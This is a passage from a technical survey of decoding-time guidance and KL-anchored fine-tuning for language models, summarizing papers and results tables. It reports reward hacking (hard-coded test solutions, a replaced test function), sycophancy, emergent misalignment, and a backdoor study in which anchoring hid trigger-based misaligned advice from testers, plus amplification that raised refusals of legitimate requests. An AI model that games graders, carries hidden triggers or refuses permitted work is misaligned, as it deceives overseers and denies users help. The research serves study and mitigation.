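A fixed strength also acts when the document and the model's memory already agree. Yuan, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Discerning and Resolving Knowledge Conflicts through Adaptive Decoding with Contextual Information-Entropy Constraint*, found that context-aware decoding reduced FLAN-T5-3B's accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries with supporting passages, from 46.0% to 38.9%. Their method, COIECD, chooses a strength for each candidate token in four steps:

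1. Take the token's surprisal with the context, $-\log p(y \mid x,c)$, and subtract the entropy of the without-context output.
2. Apply softmax to these differences, so that each token receives a share.
3. Flag tokens with unusually large shares (more than a quarter of the largest) or unusually small ones (less than four times the smallest). If only one token has an unusually small share, don't flag it.
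4. Use $t = 2$ for flagged tokens and $t = 1$ for the rest.

The entropy in step 1 is the same for every candidate, so softmax cancels it, and the published test depends only on the with-context output. In effect, the test flags tokens more than a quarter as probable as the most probable token, if there are at least two such tokens, along with the rarest tokens in the vocabulary. It therefore detects several strong candidates, which don't necessarily indicate a conflict with memory. It still worked better than a fixed strength in this experiment, raising FLAN-T5-3B's accuracy to 48.8%.

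*AdaCAD* (2024) measures disagreement directly. At each token, it calculates the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the average KL divergence of the two outputs from their midpoint $M$:

$$t = 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid x,c) \,\|\, M\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, M\big)$$

If the outputs are identical, $t$ is 1 and nothing changes. In the four-token example, the divergence is 0.088 nats, so $t$ is about 1.09. That is just enough to put A ahead of B, at 0.49 to 0.45, while D stays at 0.014.

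Khandelwal, Gupta and Agrawal (2025), in *CoCoA*, combine three signals. The first is Rényi divergence, $D$, a relative of KL that can give more weight to rare tokens. The second is the entropy gap, $\Delta H$, which is positive when the context makes the output more certain. The third is the margin $m$ between the two most probable tokens with the context. In the published formula, the context's weight $\lambda$, which serves as $t$, simplifies to

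$$\lambda = \sigma\big(5 \ln m - D - \Delta H\big)$$

apart from a negligible constant. The logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

Khandelwal and colleagues describe $\lambda$ as rising with conflict, but the formula makes it fall as $D$ rises. Because $m$ is at most 1 and $D$ is never negative, a document that makes the model more certain always receives less than half the weight. In the four-token example, $\lambda$ is practically zero, so the document is ignored. According to Jiang and colleagues, the public code's default settings instead fix $\lambda$ at 0.5 and add a separate contrast term, so $t$ is 1.5 at every token. It isn't clear which version produced the published results.

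### When the document may be wrong

COIECD and AdaCAD never use a strength below 1, so they can increase a document's influence but never reduce it. If the document is wrong, they push the model further toward the error. Jiang and colleagues call their alternative conflict-aware because it can settle a disagreement between the document and the model's own knowledge in favor of either one.

To test both directions, they first asked each model three versions of a question without a document. They kept facts that the model got right or wrong on all three, then added a document that was either true or false. This gave 400 cases in each of three groups: correction (the memory is wrong and the document is right), resistance (the memory is right and the document is wrong) and agreement (both are right).

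No fixed strength works for both correction and resistance. As $t$ increased from 0 to 0.75, Llama3-8B's accuracy rose from 2% to 71% on correction and fell from 92% to 18% on resistance. With ordinary generation, the four main models gave the right answer despite a false document in only 1.0% to 5.3% of cases. The earlier methods all scored below 3.5%.

Extrapolation didn't help with correction either. On Qwen2.5-7B, context-aware decoding reduced accuracy in that group from 89.5% to 25.8%. If the right token is already the most likely when the document is present, extrapolation can only add errors of the kinds described above. It is useful when the document has made its answer more likely but not likely enough, as with A and B in the example. The exact-match scoring also exaggerates the loss, because it counts "Sudan" followed by a copied sentence as wrong.

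The new method, Adaptive Regime Routing (ARR), compares the highest probability in each output. If the with-context output has the higher one, the method extrapolates. Otherwise, it moves back toward the model's memory. The size of the move is the Jensen–Shannon divergence divided by its maximum, $\ln 2$:

$$t = 1 \pm \mathrm{JSD}/\ln 2$$

In the four-token example, the top probability is 0.49 with the document and 0.85 without it. The method moves back to $t = 0.87$ and strengthens the memorized answer.

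| Method | Strength in the example | A (document) | B (memory) | D (stray) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary generation | 1 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| Context-aware decoding | 2 | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.30 |
| COIECD, in a full vocabulary | 2 for A and B, 1 for C and D | 0.86 | 0.12 | 0.004 |
| AdaCAD | 1.09 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.014 |
| CoCoA, published formula | about 0 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.0001 |
| CoCoA, public code | 1.5 | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
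| ARR | 0.87 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.006 |

ARR raised accuracy on resistance to between 15.8% and 33.3%, so the models still failed in at least two-thirds of these cases. It can also reject good documents. On Natural Questions, where the passages are reliable, it reduced Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 60.4% to 48.4%. Confidence is only a rough sign of truth, and a persuasive false document may produce a very confident output.

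Jiang and colleagues also ran all the methods on four standard question sets. These are the average percentages of exact matches over those sets and their own test:

| Model | Ordinary | Context-aware | COIECD | AdaCAD | CoCoA | ARR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 35.4 | 13.2 | 21.9 | 32.1 | 23.5 | 40.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 36.6 | 16.4 | 31.4 | 34.6 | 14.9 | 36.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.0 | 13.4 | 35.0 | 41.5 | 20.9 | 44.7 |
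| Llama2-13B | 42.2 | 28.0 | 37.8 | 42.3 | 37.5 | 42.3 |

Context-aware decoding scores well below ordinary generation on every model. Khandelwal and colleagues found the same in their experiments. With Llama3-8B, it raised the score on NQ-Swap from 47.8% to 77.9% but reduced the average over six question sets from 60.4% to 49.1%. The large gains from 2023 therefore apply to passages written to contradict the model, not to documents in general.

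The two groups report conflicting results for CoCoA. Khandelwal and colleagues found that it averaged 71.7% on Llama3-8B, 11 points above ordinary generation, whereas Jiang and colleagues found it 12 points below. Their prompts and question sets differ, but even on Natural Questions, one group found CoCoA better than ordinary generation and the other found it worse. ARR clearly beats ordinary generation on only one of the four models, so none of these methods is a safe default.

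### Amplifying a system prompt

A system prompt is more natural to amplify than a document, because the developer writes it and usually wants the model to follow it. Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested guidance on system prompts with many rules, including real prompts from a public chatbot store. They compared the model's outputs with and without the system prompt, and used a plausibility threshold of 0.1. Guidance improved Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on all their benchmarks, though the threshold contributed only modest gains.

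The benefit of guidance mostly disappeared once Mu and colleagues had trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers. It was also small or absent on S-RuLES, a test in which users try to get the model to break its rules. Training had larger effects, and the trained model followed system prompts better than the commercial model GPT-4o-mini on every benchmark. They suggest that guidance amplifies mechanisms the model already has. If so, training may have strengthened the same mechanisms, though the experiment doesn't test this.

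Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Steer Model beyond Assistant*, replace the system prompt instead of deleting it. They compare the developer's prompt with a default one such as "You are a helpful assistant", and amplify the difference:

$$q(y) = \mathrm{softmax}\big[z_{\text{sys}}(y) + \alpha\,(z_{\text{sys}}(y) - z_{\text{def}}(y))\big]$$

This is context-aware decoding with a different counterfactual input, and $t$ is again $1 + \alpha$. They report gains of up to 8.5 points on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows checkable instructions such as length limits. They also report a 45-point increase in refusals on OffTopicEval, which tests whether a specialized assistant declines requests outside its subject.

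The IFEval gain of 8.5 points was for Llama-3.1-8B at $t = 2$. The other four models gained between 1.1 and 2.5 points, but at $t = 3$ they scored lower than with no amplification. Moderate amplification made Qwen-2.5-7B less sensitive to wording. Across five phrasings of the same instructions, its accuracy ranged from 56.8% to 63.8% without amplification and from 65.0% to 68.6% at $t = 2$.

The refusals had a cost, because the models also turned away more legitimate requests. Dong and colleagues describe acceptance of legitimate requests as stable or rising, but in their main results it fell in all five models. They then tried comparing the developer's prompt with an explicit description of the unwanted behavior, a "negative prompt" about an overly helpful assistant that answers everything. For Llama-3.1-8B, the two comparisons gave:

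| Comparison prompt | Strength | Accepts legitimate requests | Refuses off-topic requests | Refuses disguised off-topic requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 98.9% | 17.9% | 1.4% |
| Default assistant | 2 | 72.5% | 60.6% | 15.4% |
| Default assistant | 3 | 43.9% | 80.7% | 30.4% |
| Overly helpful assistant | 2 | 98.2% | 44.1% | 3.1% |
| Overly helpful assistant | 3 | 97.1% | 55.3% | 3.5% |

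With the default prompt, the difference seems to include a general tendency to refuse, and amplifying it affects good requests as well as bad ones. The negative prompt isolates the intended behavior much better but has almost no effect on requests disguised to look relevant. A developer has to choose the comparison as carefully here as when measuring dependence.

Amplification also affected abilities unrelated to the instruction. With a system prompt that described a weak student, Qwen-2.5-14B solved 91% of grade-school mathematics problems before amplification and only 11% at $t = 3$. Its accuracy fell even when the prompt described a strong student, from 92.5% to 75.5%.

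Kim, Kang and Kim (2026), in *SyRuP*, add a small trained component. They leave the language model frozen and train a reward head, a network that scores how well each possible next token fits the system prompt, on about 65,000 pairs of better and worse answers. At each step, the software takes the ten most probable tokens and picks the one with the highest value of

$$z_{\text{sys}}(y) + 0.05\, r(y) + 2\,\big[z_{\text{sys}}(y) - z_{\text{neutral}}(y)\big]$$

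where $r$ is the trained score and $z_{\text{neutral}}$ comes from a neutral system prompt. Without $r$, this is guidance at $t = 3$.

On Multifaceted-Bench, where another model grades answers from 1 to 5, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 3.25 normally, 3.43 with the reward head, 3.68 with guidance and 3.95 with both. Guidance contributed more than the trained reward head. The combination also helped the model follow the system prompt when a user contradicted it over several turns, but accuracy rose only from 6.5% to 25.0%. On IFEval, the method ranked first for one of three models and second for the other two.

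### Help for some prompts and harm for others

Guidance can improve the average result while making results worse on many individual prompts. *Commitment Before Realization* (Zhou, Wang and Van de Cruys, 2026) studied this with LLaDA-Instruct, a masked diffusion language model, which starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over many steps, not necessarily from left to right. The study covered 13 tasks, such as writing a sentence that includes certain words, with 200 prompts each and a guidance strength equivalent to $t = 3$. Every task included some prompts that needed guidance to succeed, some that succeeded without it, some that guidance harmed and some that failed either way.

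They also derive when a small amount of guidance helps. Let $S(y)$ be the chance that the finished text will succeed if the next token is $y$ and the rest is generated without guidance. At $t = 1$, the rate at which more guidance changes the chance of success is

$$\mathrm{Cov}\Big(\log \frac{p(y \mid x,c)}{p(y \mid x)},\; S(y)\Big)$$

with the covariance taken over the with-context output. Guidance helps at that step only if the tokens it favors are also the ones that lead to success. The same formula applies to one step of an ordinary language model. In the four-token example, it gives +0.47 if only A leads to success and −0.49 if only B does. Raising $t$ by 0.1 would therefore add about 5 percentage points to the chance of success in the first case and remove about 5 in the second. The sign depends on whether the document is right, which the two distributions alone can't establish.

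When guidance did help LLaDA, the benefit often came early. Zhou and colleagues estimated, for each prompt, the earliest point at which they could turn guidance off without losing much. The median point was between 16% and 42% of the way through generation on the 12 tasks where they could estimate one. Stopping there never lowered a task's success rate by as much as 3 percentage points compared with full guidance. Late guidance was harmful on a sentiment task, where stopping early raised success from 66.6% to 70.8%.

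Finding each prompt's stopping point requires many trial runs. A predictor that needs less computation worked within a task but did no better than chance on new kinds of task. These results are from one diffusion model, and ordinary language models may differ in how often guidance causes harm and when it helps.

### What it costs to leave the weights alone

Guidance requires a second forward pass (a run of the model) for every token. Kim and colleagues measured latency at 2.02 times normal with guidance alone, 2.18 times with guidance and their reward head, and 1.04 times with the head alone. *How to Guide Your Language Flow* (Dilip, Chen and colleagues, 2026) avoids the extra pass in diffusion language models by deriving the guidance signal from the model's internal states.

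The software also needs the model's full next-token distribution, which many commercial services don't provide. Most tests therefore use small open models, and there are no results for the largest commercial models. *Guidance Contrastive Token Credit Assignment for Discrete Policy Optimization* (2026) describes guidance as not widely used when running large language models.

Because the weights don't change, a developer can set the strength for each request or turn guidance off. The model's output without the context also stays the same, so it needs no anchor. But the added dependence exists only in the software that picks the tokens, so anyone who runs the same weights with ordinary software gets the original behavior, unless the developer first trains the guided behavior into the weights.

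## Holding behavior without the context to the original model

Fine-tuning, unlike guidance, builds a change into the weights, but the change can also reach prompts that the developer never trained on. The context-ablated anchor is meant to limit that spread by holding the output without the context close to the original model's. (No-context anchoring, despite the similar name, has the opposite aim of making a model ignore its context.)

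### The loss and the training step

Written out token by token, the loss is

$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,c,y)} \sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, c, y_{<t}) \;+\; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{\tilde y \sim p_0(\cdot \mid x)} \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(p_0(\cdot \mid x, \tilde y_{<t}) \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, \tilde y_{<t})\big)$$

The first part is ordinary supervised fine-tuning with the context $c$ in the prompt. In the second part, the frozen model writes an answer $\tilde y$ to the request alone, and both models then predict each of its tokens. Averaged over such answers, the sum is the KL divergence between the two models' distributions over whole answers. A training run goes like this:

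1. Save a frozen copy of the model, $p_0$, and collect anchor requests that don't include the context.
2. Draw a batch of task examples and compute the usual loss with the context in the prompt.
3. Draw a batch of anchor requests, with answers from the frozen model.
4. Run both models over those answers and compute the KL divergence between their distributions at each token.
5. Multiply the penalty by $\lambda$, add it to the task loss, and update only the model in training.
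6. Repeat steps 2 to 5. From time to time, test the behavior under contexts that neither part of the loss covers.

The last step is necessary because the loss constrains behavior in only two conditions, with the chosen context and without it. Experiments are needed to determine whether the anchor also protects behavior under a third prompt.

At the start, the two models are identical, so the penalty and its gradient are both zero and the first update comes from the task alone. The penalty affects training only once the model's output without the context has moved away from the original's. It penalizes some ways of learning the task more than others, but can't teach the model anything new.

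Each step takes more computation than ordinary fine-tuning because the model also has to process the anchor text, but it isn't always necessary to keep a second model in memory. In *LLM-as-Jev*, Li and Wagle (2026) trained small models to choose among numbered options. They ran the frozen model once before training and stored its 64 most probable tokens at each anchored position, which took about half a kilobyte per position, compared with 0.6 to 1.0 megabytes for the full vocabulary. Anchoring still made training about 2.2 times slower, mostly because the anchors covered several possible answers to each question.

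### Forward KL for examples, reverse KL for rewards

The loss above uses forward KL, with the frozen model as the first argument. Zhao and colleagues use this direction for persona-preserving regularization in supervised training. In their setup, the context is a system prompt and the anchor is the model's default format with no system message. Forward KL protects everything the original model would have produced. Because the text comes from the frozen model, a developer can generate all of it in advance.

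For the same reason, there is a cheap approximation called replay. The developer samples answers from the frozen model without the context, adds them to the training data and trains on everything with the ordinary loss. To see why this works, expand the divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p_0(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\big) = \mathbb{E}_{\tilde y \sim p_0}\big[\log p_0(\tilde y \mid x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\tilde y \sim p_0}\big[-\log p_\theta(\tilde y \mid x)\big]$$

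The first term doesn't depend on $\theta$. The second is the usual training loss on the frozen model's answers, so minimizing it on enough fresh samples minimizes the divergence. Replay is noisier because each position gives one sampled token instead of a whole distribution, and the model may memorize the samples if there are few of them.

In reinforcement learning, Zhao and colleagues reverse the order and take the text from the model in training:

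$$\lambda\, \mathbb{E}_x\, \mathbb{E}_{\tilde y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)} \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, \tilde y_{<t}) \,\|\, p_0(\cdot \mid x, \tilde y_{<t})\big)$$

Zhao and colleagues want to penalize answers that the original model would rarely give, such as a new way to cheat. Suppose training raises the rate of some exploit from one in a million answers to one in ten, and all other answers shrink in proportion. The forward KL is only about 0.11 nats, because the original model's usual answers have become only slightly less likely. The reverse KL is about 1.06 nats, ten times as much. The exploit would also almost never appear in text from the original model, but it appears in the current model's text as soon as the problem arises. The argument is sound, but they report no run with the directions swapped, so it isn't clear how much the choice matters in practice.

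### Confining a behavior taught by example

After OpenAI rewarded a chatbot for creature metaphors under a "nerdy" persona, the chatbot began to mention goblins in conversations where they made no sense. Zhao and colleagues reproduced this problem on a small scale in their main supervised test. They had a model write answers to about 10,000 ordinary requests, kept only the answers that mentioned a goblin, and fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on them under the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant." They then tested the models under that prompt and more than a dozen others, including one that banned unnecessary talk of creatures.

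A second dataset taught reward hacking. In its examples, the assistant writes code that recognizes the specific test cases instead of solving the problem. The researchers counted a solution as a hack if it passed the visible tests and failed hidden ones. These are the percentages of answers that showed each behavior:

| Model and method | Goblins, training prompt | Goblins, other prompts | Hacking, training prompt | Hacking, other prompts |
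|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, no anchor | 56.0 | 39.4 | 69.0 | 69.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, forward KL | 61.0 | 4.5 | 74.2 | 10.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, replay | 62.7 | 4.0 | 85.1 | 9.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no anchor | 60.1 | 50.5 | 87.9 | 87.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, forward KL | 64.0 | 6.1 | 86.7 | 24.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, replay | 64.7 | 5.4 | 86.7 | 25.0 |

With the anchor, the models learned the behavior under the training prompt about as well as they had without the anchor, and mostly stopped showing it elsewhere. The penalty covered only the format with no system message, so its effect generalized to the other prompts. The generalization was incomplete for Llama, which still hacked about a quarter of the time under prompts where it had not been trained to.

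Replay did about as well as the exact penalty. That is good news for developers who can't run two models during training.

The same method also makes backdoors harder to detect. Zhao and colleagues trained Llama on 6,000 conversations containing risky financial advice, each with a trigger in the system prompt, such as a random code string or a date in 2031. They then asked the models general questions outside finance. Without the anchor, the models gave misaligned answers 57% to 67% of the time with the trigger and 28% to 49% without it. With the anchor, they did so 60% to 69% of the time with the trigger and 2% to 5% without it. This result is useful to a developer who wants a narrow specialty, but also to an attacker, because a tester who didn't know the trigger would see far fewer misaligned answers.

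### The shared-default account of why behaviors spread

Zhao and colleagues argue that an anchor on one prompt can protect a dozen others because a model has a default persona, the helpful assistant it presents when nobody has told it to be anything else, and this persona influences its behavior under every prompt. Training under a prompt close to the default changes this shared persona, so the behavior spreads to other prompts, while training under a prompt far from the default changes something more local.

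Their first evidence is the experiment described earlier, in which a model trained to accept all harmful requests still accepted 26.2% of them when a system prompt told it to refuse. A trained default can therefore partly survive a contrary instruction. This is compatible with a shared persona, but it could also mean that a 4-billion-parameter model follows system prompts imperfectly.

The larger test compares 120 fine-tuned models: two base models, four behaviors and 15 training prompts. For each, the researchers computed narrowness, which is how often the behavior appears under the training prompt minus its average under other prompts:

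$$\Delta(s) = B(s; s) - \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s' \in S} B(s'; s)$$

Here $B(s'; s)$ is the rate under prompt $s'$ after training under prompt $s$, and $S$ is the set of other prompts, leaving out any that ask for the behavior. A high value means that the behavior stayed where the developer taught it. (A low value can also mean that the model never learned it, so the rate under the training prompt should accompany the score.)

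Before any fine-tuning, the researchers also measured each prompt's distance from the default. They averaged the model's middle-layer activations over 10,000 web texts under each prompt, then took the cosine distance between that average and the one for the default. Prompts further from the default led to narrower behaviors, with an average correlation of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama. (The abstract describes this as a correlation with similarity, which reverses the direction.) The strength of the correlation varied between behaviors, so the distance can be used to rank candidate prompts but not to predict how far a behavior will spread.

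This correlation could also arise because training spreads to any prompt with similar internal activations, and prompts near the default have more such neighbors. To test causation, Zhao and colleagues moved a prompt closer to the default and repeated the fine-tuning. They first used web text unrelated to the later task to train the model, under a "playful mentor" prompt, to answer as it would with no system prompt. When they then taught it a behavior under the mentor prompt, narrowness fell from 61.9 to 51.3 points for goblins, from 26.0 to 5.6 for sycophancy (agreeing with a user's wrong answer) and from 18.5 to −0.1 for reward hacking.

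The controls make this result less decisive. Matching the mentor prompt to three other personas also reduced narrowness, though usually by less. Another control used preliminary training on two personas unrelated to the mentor prompt, which left the prompt's distance to the default almost unchanged. Narrowness still fell by 9.1 points for sycophancy and rose by 7.5 for reward hacking, so effects of that size may be noise or a general consequence of extra training. In the main experiment, the drops for sycophancy and reward hacking are clearly larger than that, but the drop for goblins is not.

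The anchor doesn't depend on this account being right. If the account is right, it explains why the default prompt is a good place to put the anchor. It also implies that a generic prompt such as "You are a helpful assistant" is a bad place to teach anything developers want to contain.

### Prompts that explain a behavior away

Developers can also reduce spread without a penalty term by changing the prompt they train under. In inoculation prompting, they give every training example an instruction that asks for the unwanted behavior, train as usual, and leave the instruction out afterwards. Two groups independently developed the technique in October 2025 and settled on one name.

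In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen-2-7B on coding solutions that all cheated by hard-coding the expected result. The training prompts included requests such as "Your code should only work on the provided test case". When tested without such a request, the model cheated less and solved more problems than one trained on the same data with plain prompts. Models trained with two of the four inoculation prompts also outperformed the original model. The technique also reduced sycophancy in arithmetic, toxicity in replies to online posts, and reliance on a misleading cue in restaurant reviews.

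Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) showed in their own *Inoculation Prompting* how selective the effect can be. They trained GPT-4.1 on Spanish answers written in capital letters. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model learned to capitalize but still answered in English. They also used the technique against emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on something narrow, such as insecure code, becomes broadly malicious. Adding the line "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts largely prevented this for three datasets, and the models still learned the narrow behavior.

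They propose that the instruction works by making the behavior less surprising. When training raises the probability $p$ of a target token, the push on that token's raw score is $1 - p$. If the model gives the token a probability of 1% under a plain prompt, the push is 0.99. If an instruction raises the probability to 90%, the push is only 0.10, so training puts much less pressure on the model to change in general. In one experiment that fits this explanation well, Tan and colleagues first taught a model that "Bob" speaks Spanish. The prompt "You are Bob" then worked as an inoculation against Spanish, and the equivalent prompt for a character who wrote in capitals had a weaker effect.

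This also suggests choosing the instruction that most strongly elicits the behavior before training. Wichers and colleagues measured how strongly each candidate did so and how well it then protected the model, and the two correlated at 0.57 to 0.90 in four of their five cases. In the fifth, the base model didn't follow instructions, so no candidate elicited the behavior and the test was useless. Small changes in wording could matter a great deal. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced sycophancy much more than "Respond as if the above solution is correct" did.

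An earlier method, conditional fine-tuning, works on the same principle. In *Conditional Language Learning with Context*, Zhang, Li and Wu (2024) trained LLaMA-2 models on medical textbooks. They put a sentence before each passage saying that it came from a medical textbook, and excluded that sentence from the loss. Without that sentence, the 7-billion-parameter model stayed closer to the original on general web text than it did after ordinary training, with a KL divergence of 0.036 instead of 0.082 nats per token. It learned the medical facts as well as it did with ordinary training. In these tests, a random identifier worked about as well as the informative sentence, because the model learned to associate the identifier with medicine.

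A distinctive context alone can reduce spread, but not reliably. In Zhao and colleagues' backdoor experiments, a model trained with a random code string in the system prompt still gave misaligned answers 49.3% of the time under other prompts before they added the anchor. Inoculation has a related weakness because its loss has no term for the model's output without the instruction. Tan and colleagues found that a system prompt could easily bring back inoculated behaviors. Even "You write secure code" could elicit broad misalignment from a model inoculated during training on insecure code. Inoculation also requires the developer to know in advance which behavior to name, whereas an anchor requires no description of what might go wrong.

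### Suppressing an exploit in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a harder test because the model has to find the bad behavior without being shown it. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a flawed grader. They told the model in each problem that the grader would call a function named `run_tests()`, and the grader accepted the model's own version of this function. The model could therefore get the same reward for defining an empty test as for solving the problem.

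The training method, GRPO, samples several answers to each problem and reinforces those that earn more than the others. Training used a system prompt that described an expert Python programmer. The anchor used no system prompt, with a weight of 0.05. The researchers compared it with plain GRPO, with a policy KL penalty of the same weight, and with inoculation, for which the training prompt described the loophole and invited the model to use it. They tested every model under four prompts: the programmer prompt, no system prompt, a generic assistant prompt and one that prohibited reward hacking. The accuracy columns show percentages, with standard deviations across runs for the programmer prompt:

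| Method | Accuracy, programmer prompt | Mean accuracy, four prompts | Hacking rate, range over prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 38.0 | 39.5 | 0% |
| GRPO alone | 45.4 ± 6.3 | 44.0 | 41.8–54.7% |
| Policy KL penalty | 40.7 ± 1.8 | 40.3 | 0% |
| Inoculation prompting | 39.1 ± 3.7 | 39.1 | 23.3–45.1% |
| Anchor without system prompt | 44.2 ± 3.8 | 44.2 | 0–0.2% |

With GRPO alone, the model hacked 53.6% of the time even under the prompt that told it not to. With the anchor, it almost never did, and the drop is far too large to be chance. The policy KL penalty prevented hacking just as well, so the case for the anchor over this older penalty rests on accuracy, where the evidence is weaker. The anchor's advantage under the programmer prompt is 3.5 points, from a few runs whose results varied by about as much. The anchored model was more accurate under all four prompts, which adds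 some support, but all four comparisons use the same runs and the same problems.

The comparison with inoculation also needs care. Both 2025 papers tested inoculation only in supervised training, where the bad examples already exist. Here the model wrote its own answers under a prompt that gave it the exploit, so it could earn full reward without learning to program. This may be why its accuracy didn't improve. The comparison didn't include the procedure Wichers and colleagues had suggested for reinforcement learning, in which the model answers a plain prompt and the inoculation appears only when training on those answers.

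### Why the anchor confined one behavior and removed another

In supervised training, the anchor tied a behavior to its prompt. The goblin rate stayed near 60% under the training prompt, and goblins nearly disappeared elsewhere. In reinforcement learning, hacking also disappeared under the programmer prompt used in training, although the anchor didn't directly constrain behavior there. If the anchor only confined learned behavior to the training prompt, the model should have kept hacking under that prompt and stopped under the others.

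Zhao and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because supervised examples always contain the behavior, whereas reinforcement learning can only reinforce answers the model produces. If the anchor makes hacking less likely across all prompts, the model may not produce the exploit often enough to learn it.

The arithmetic makes this plausible. The run had 200 updates, each with 16 answers to each of 16 problems, or 51,200 answers. If each answer had a one in 1,000 chance of containing the exploit, the model would produce it about 51 times even without reinforcement, and with reinforcement each success would make the next more likely. At one in 100,000, the expected number would be about 0.5.

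But they didn't test this hypothesis. The two experiments also involved different behaviors, and one used forward KL with a weight of 1 while the other used reverse KL with a weight of 0.05. A direct test would let a model learn the exploit first and only then add the anchor. If the explanation is right, hacking should persist under the training prompt, because the model would keep finding the exploit there and training would keep reinforcing it. Swapping the KL directions would test whether they explain the difference in results instead.

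An anchor that works by preventing the model from discovering the exploit may fail when training runs longer, when the model samples more answers, or when it is capable enough to work out the exploit from the problem statement. All the evidence so far comes from one 4-billion-parameter model and one exploit, which the problem statement practically pointed to.

### Choosing the anchor prompts

An anchor protects behavior on prompts like its own, but it isn't obvious how far that protection extends. In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to give harmful medical advice and tried to keep it well behaved on everything else, deliberately using only about 300 examples of good behavior. Adding these examples to the training data didn't help. Giving them more weight did, but the model then learned the medical task less well. The two best trade-offs among the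 seven methods they compared came from a KL penalty toward the original model on the same examples and from training on pairs of good and bad answers.

The gap between the penalty and simple mixing surprised one commenter, who pointed out that the two should be nearly equivalent if the original model wrote the examples. The derivation of replay supports this, as do Zhao and colleagues' results, in which replay matched the penalty. The gap probably comes from the source of the answers. Replay uses the frozen model's own answers, while examples from elsewhere pull the model toward someone else's style and give it only one token to learn from at each position. Azarbal and colleagues didn't run the comparison that would settle this.

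They also found that anchor data had to resemble the behavior it was meant to protect. In a second experiment, they trained a 2-billion-parameter model on greatest common divisors, with users who always proposed the right answer. The model became sycophantic and began to confirm wrong answers too. Only corrections of wrong answers about greatest common divisors prevented this on the same kind of problem. Corrections about capital cities did not. (Results in this experiment varied a lot between runs.)

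A toy task showed the same pattern more clearly. The researchers taught a model to assign colors to points according to a trigger word, then reversed the colors for words about positive emotions. Accuracy on every other category fell to zero. Adding examples with one word from another category restored accuracy mostly for that word alone. With five words, accuracy began to recover in other categories too, but most slowly for words about negative emotions, which were closest to the changed ones. Behavior close to the task therefore needs the most anchor data.

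An anchor can also be too close. The researchers behind *Context-Free Synthetic Data Mitigates Forgetting* trained Olmo-1B, a small model, on mathematics and added different kinds of text to preserve its earlier abilities:

| Text added to the training data | Earlier abilities, average score | Grade-school mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| (Original model, no training) | 29.50 | 1.59 |
| None | 23.55 | 29.49 |
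| Original model's answers to the training questions | 25.05 | 19.71 |
| Data from the model's original training | 24.73 | 15.09 |
| Text the original model generated with no prompt | 28.24 | 29.34 |

The original model's answers to the training questions were mostly wrong, so adding them to the training data trained the model toward two different answers to the same prompt. Adding text generated from an empty prompt avoided this conflict and preserved most of what ordinary training destroyed. The last row uses the best of four amounts of text. With the same amount of added text as the two rows above it, the scores were 27.38 and 26.00, still well above both.

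The replay derivation applies here too. A language model assigns a probability to every possible text, so the developer can estimate the divergence between the two models over all texts using samples generated from only the start-of-text marker. The estimate is approximate because the sampling left out the least likely tokens. Rare requests will also hardly ever appear in these samples, so to protect a specific behavior, such as refusing to act without approval, the developer needs anchor requests that lack the approval they would normally contain.

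### Choosing the weight

Behavior drifts if the weight is too low, and the model doesn't learn the task if it is too high. In Zhao and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiment, any weight from 0.01 to 1 held the hacking rate at or below 0.7% under the ordinary test prompts. When a prompt described the exploit and encouraged the model to use it, the model still hacked 7.6% of the time at the lowest weight, and less at higher ones. The main drawback of higher weights was lower accuracy. The amount of replayed text has a similar effect. For Olmo-1B, replayed text equal to 10% of the training data recovered most of the lost abilities, while 200% reduced the mathematics score to 22.52.

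Benchmark scores are a poor guide to whether the anchor weight is high enough. Li and Wagle trained two Qwen models with anchor weights of 1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0. Their anchors covered parts of the output on the training prompts, with no context removed, so the study is weak evidence about confining a behavior to one context. It does show how a model can drift without an anchor. With full fine-tuning, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 80.1% on the main benchmark with the strongest anchor and 79.7% with none. But without an anchor, it kept writing after giving its answer on 69 of 231 questions, compared with one question at a weight of 0.01.

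The smaller model, with 0.6 billion parameters, drifted in ordinary conversation too. Out of 560 chat replies, 7 newly failed to end when the anchor had a weight of 1, and 20 when it had a weight of 0. The model's average on general benchmarks was slightly higher without the anchor, so a developer who looked only at those scores would have chosen the worst setting. Training a small adapter instead of all the model's parameters didn't solve the problem, since 38 replies newly failed to end when that version was trained without anchors.

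Li and Wagle trained each configuration only once, so differences of a point or two mean little. Their KL weights also don't carry over to other projects, because the right weight depends on the size of the task loss and on whether the software sums or averages the KL term over tokens. A developer can instead choose an acceptable KL divergence from the original model, measure the divergence on anchor prompts held out from training, and raise the weight until it falls below that limit.

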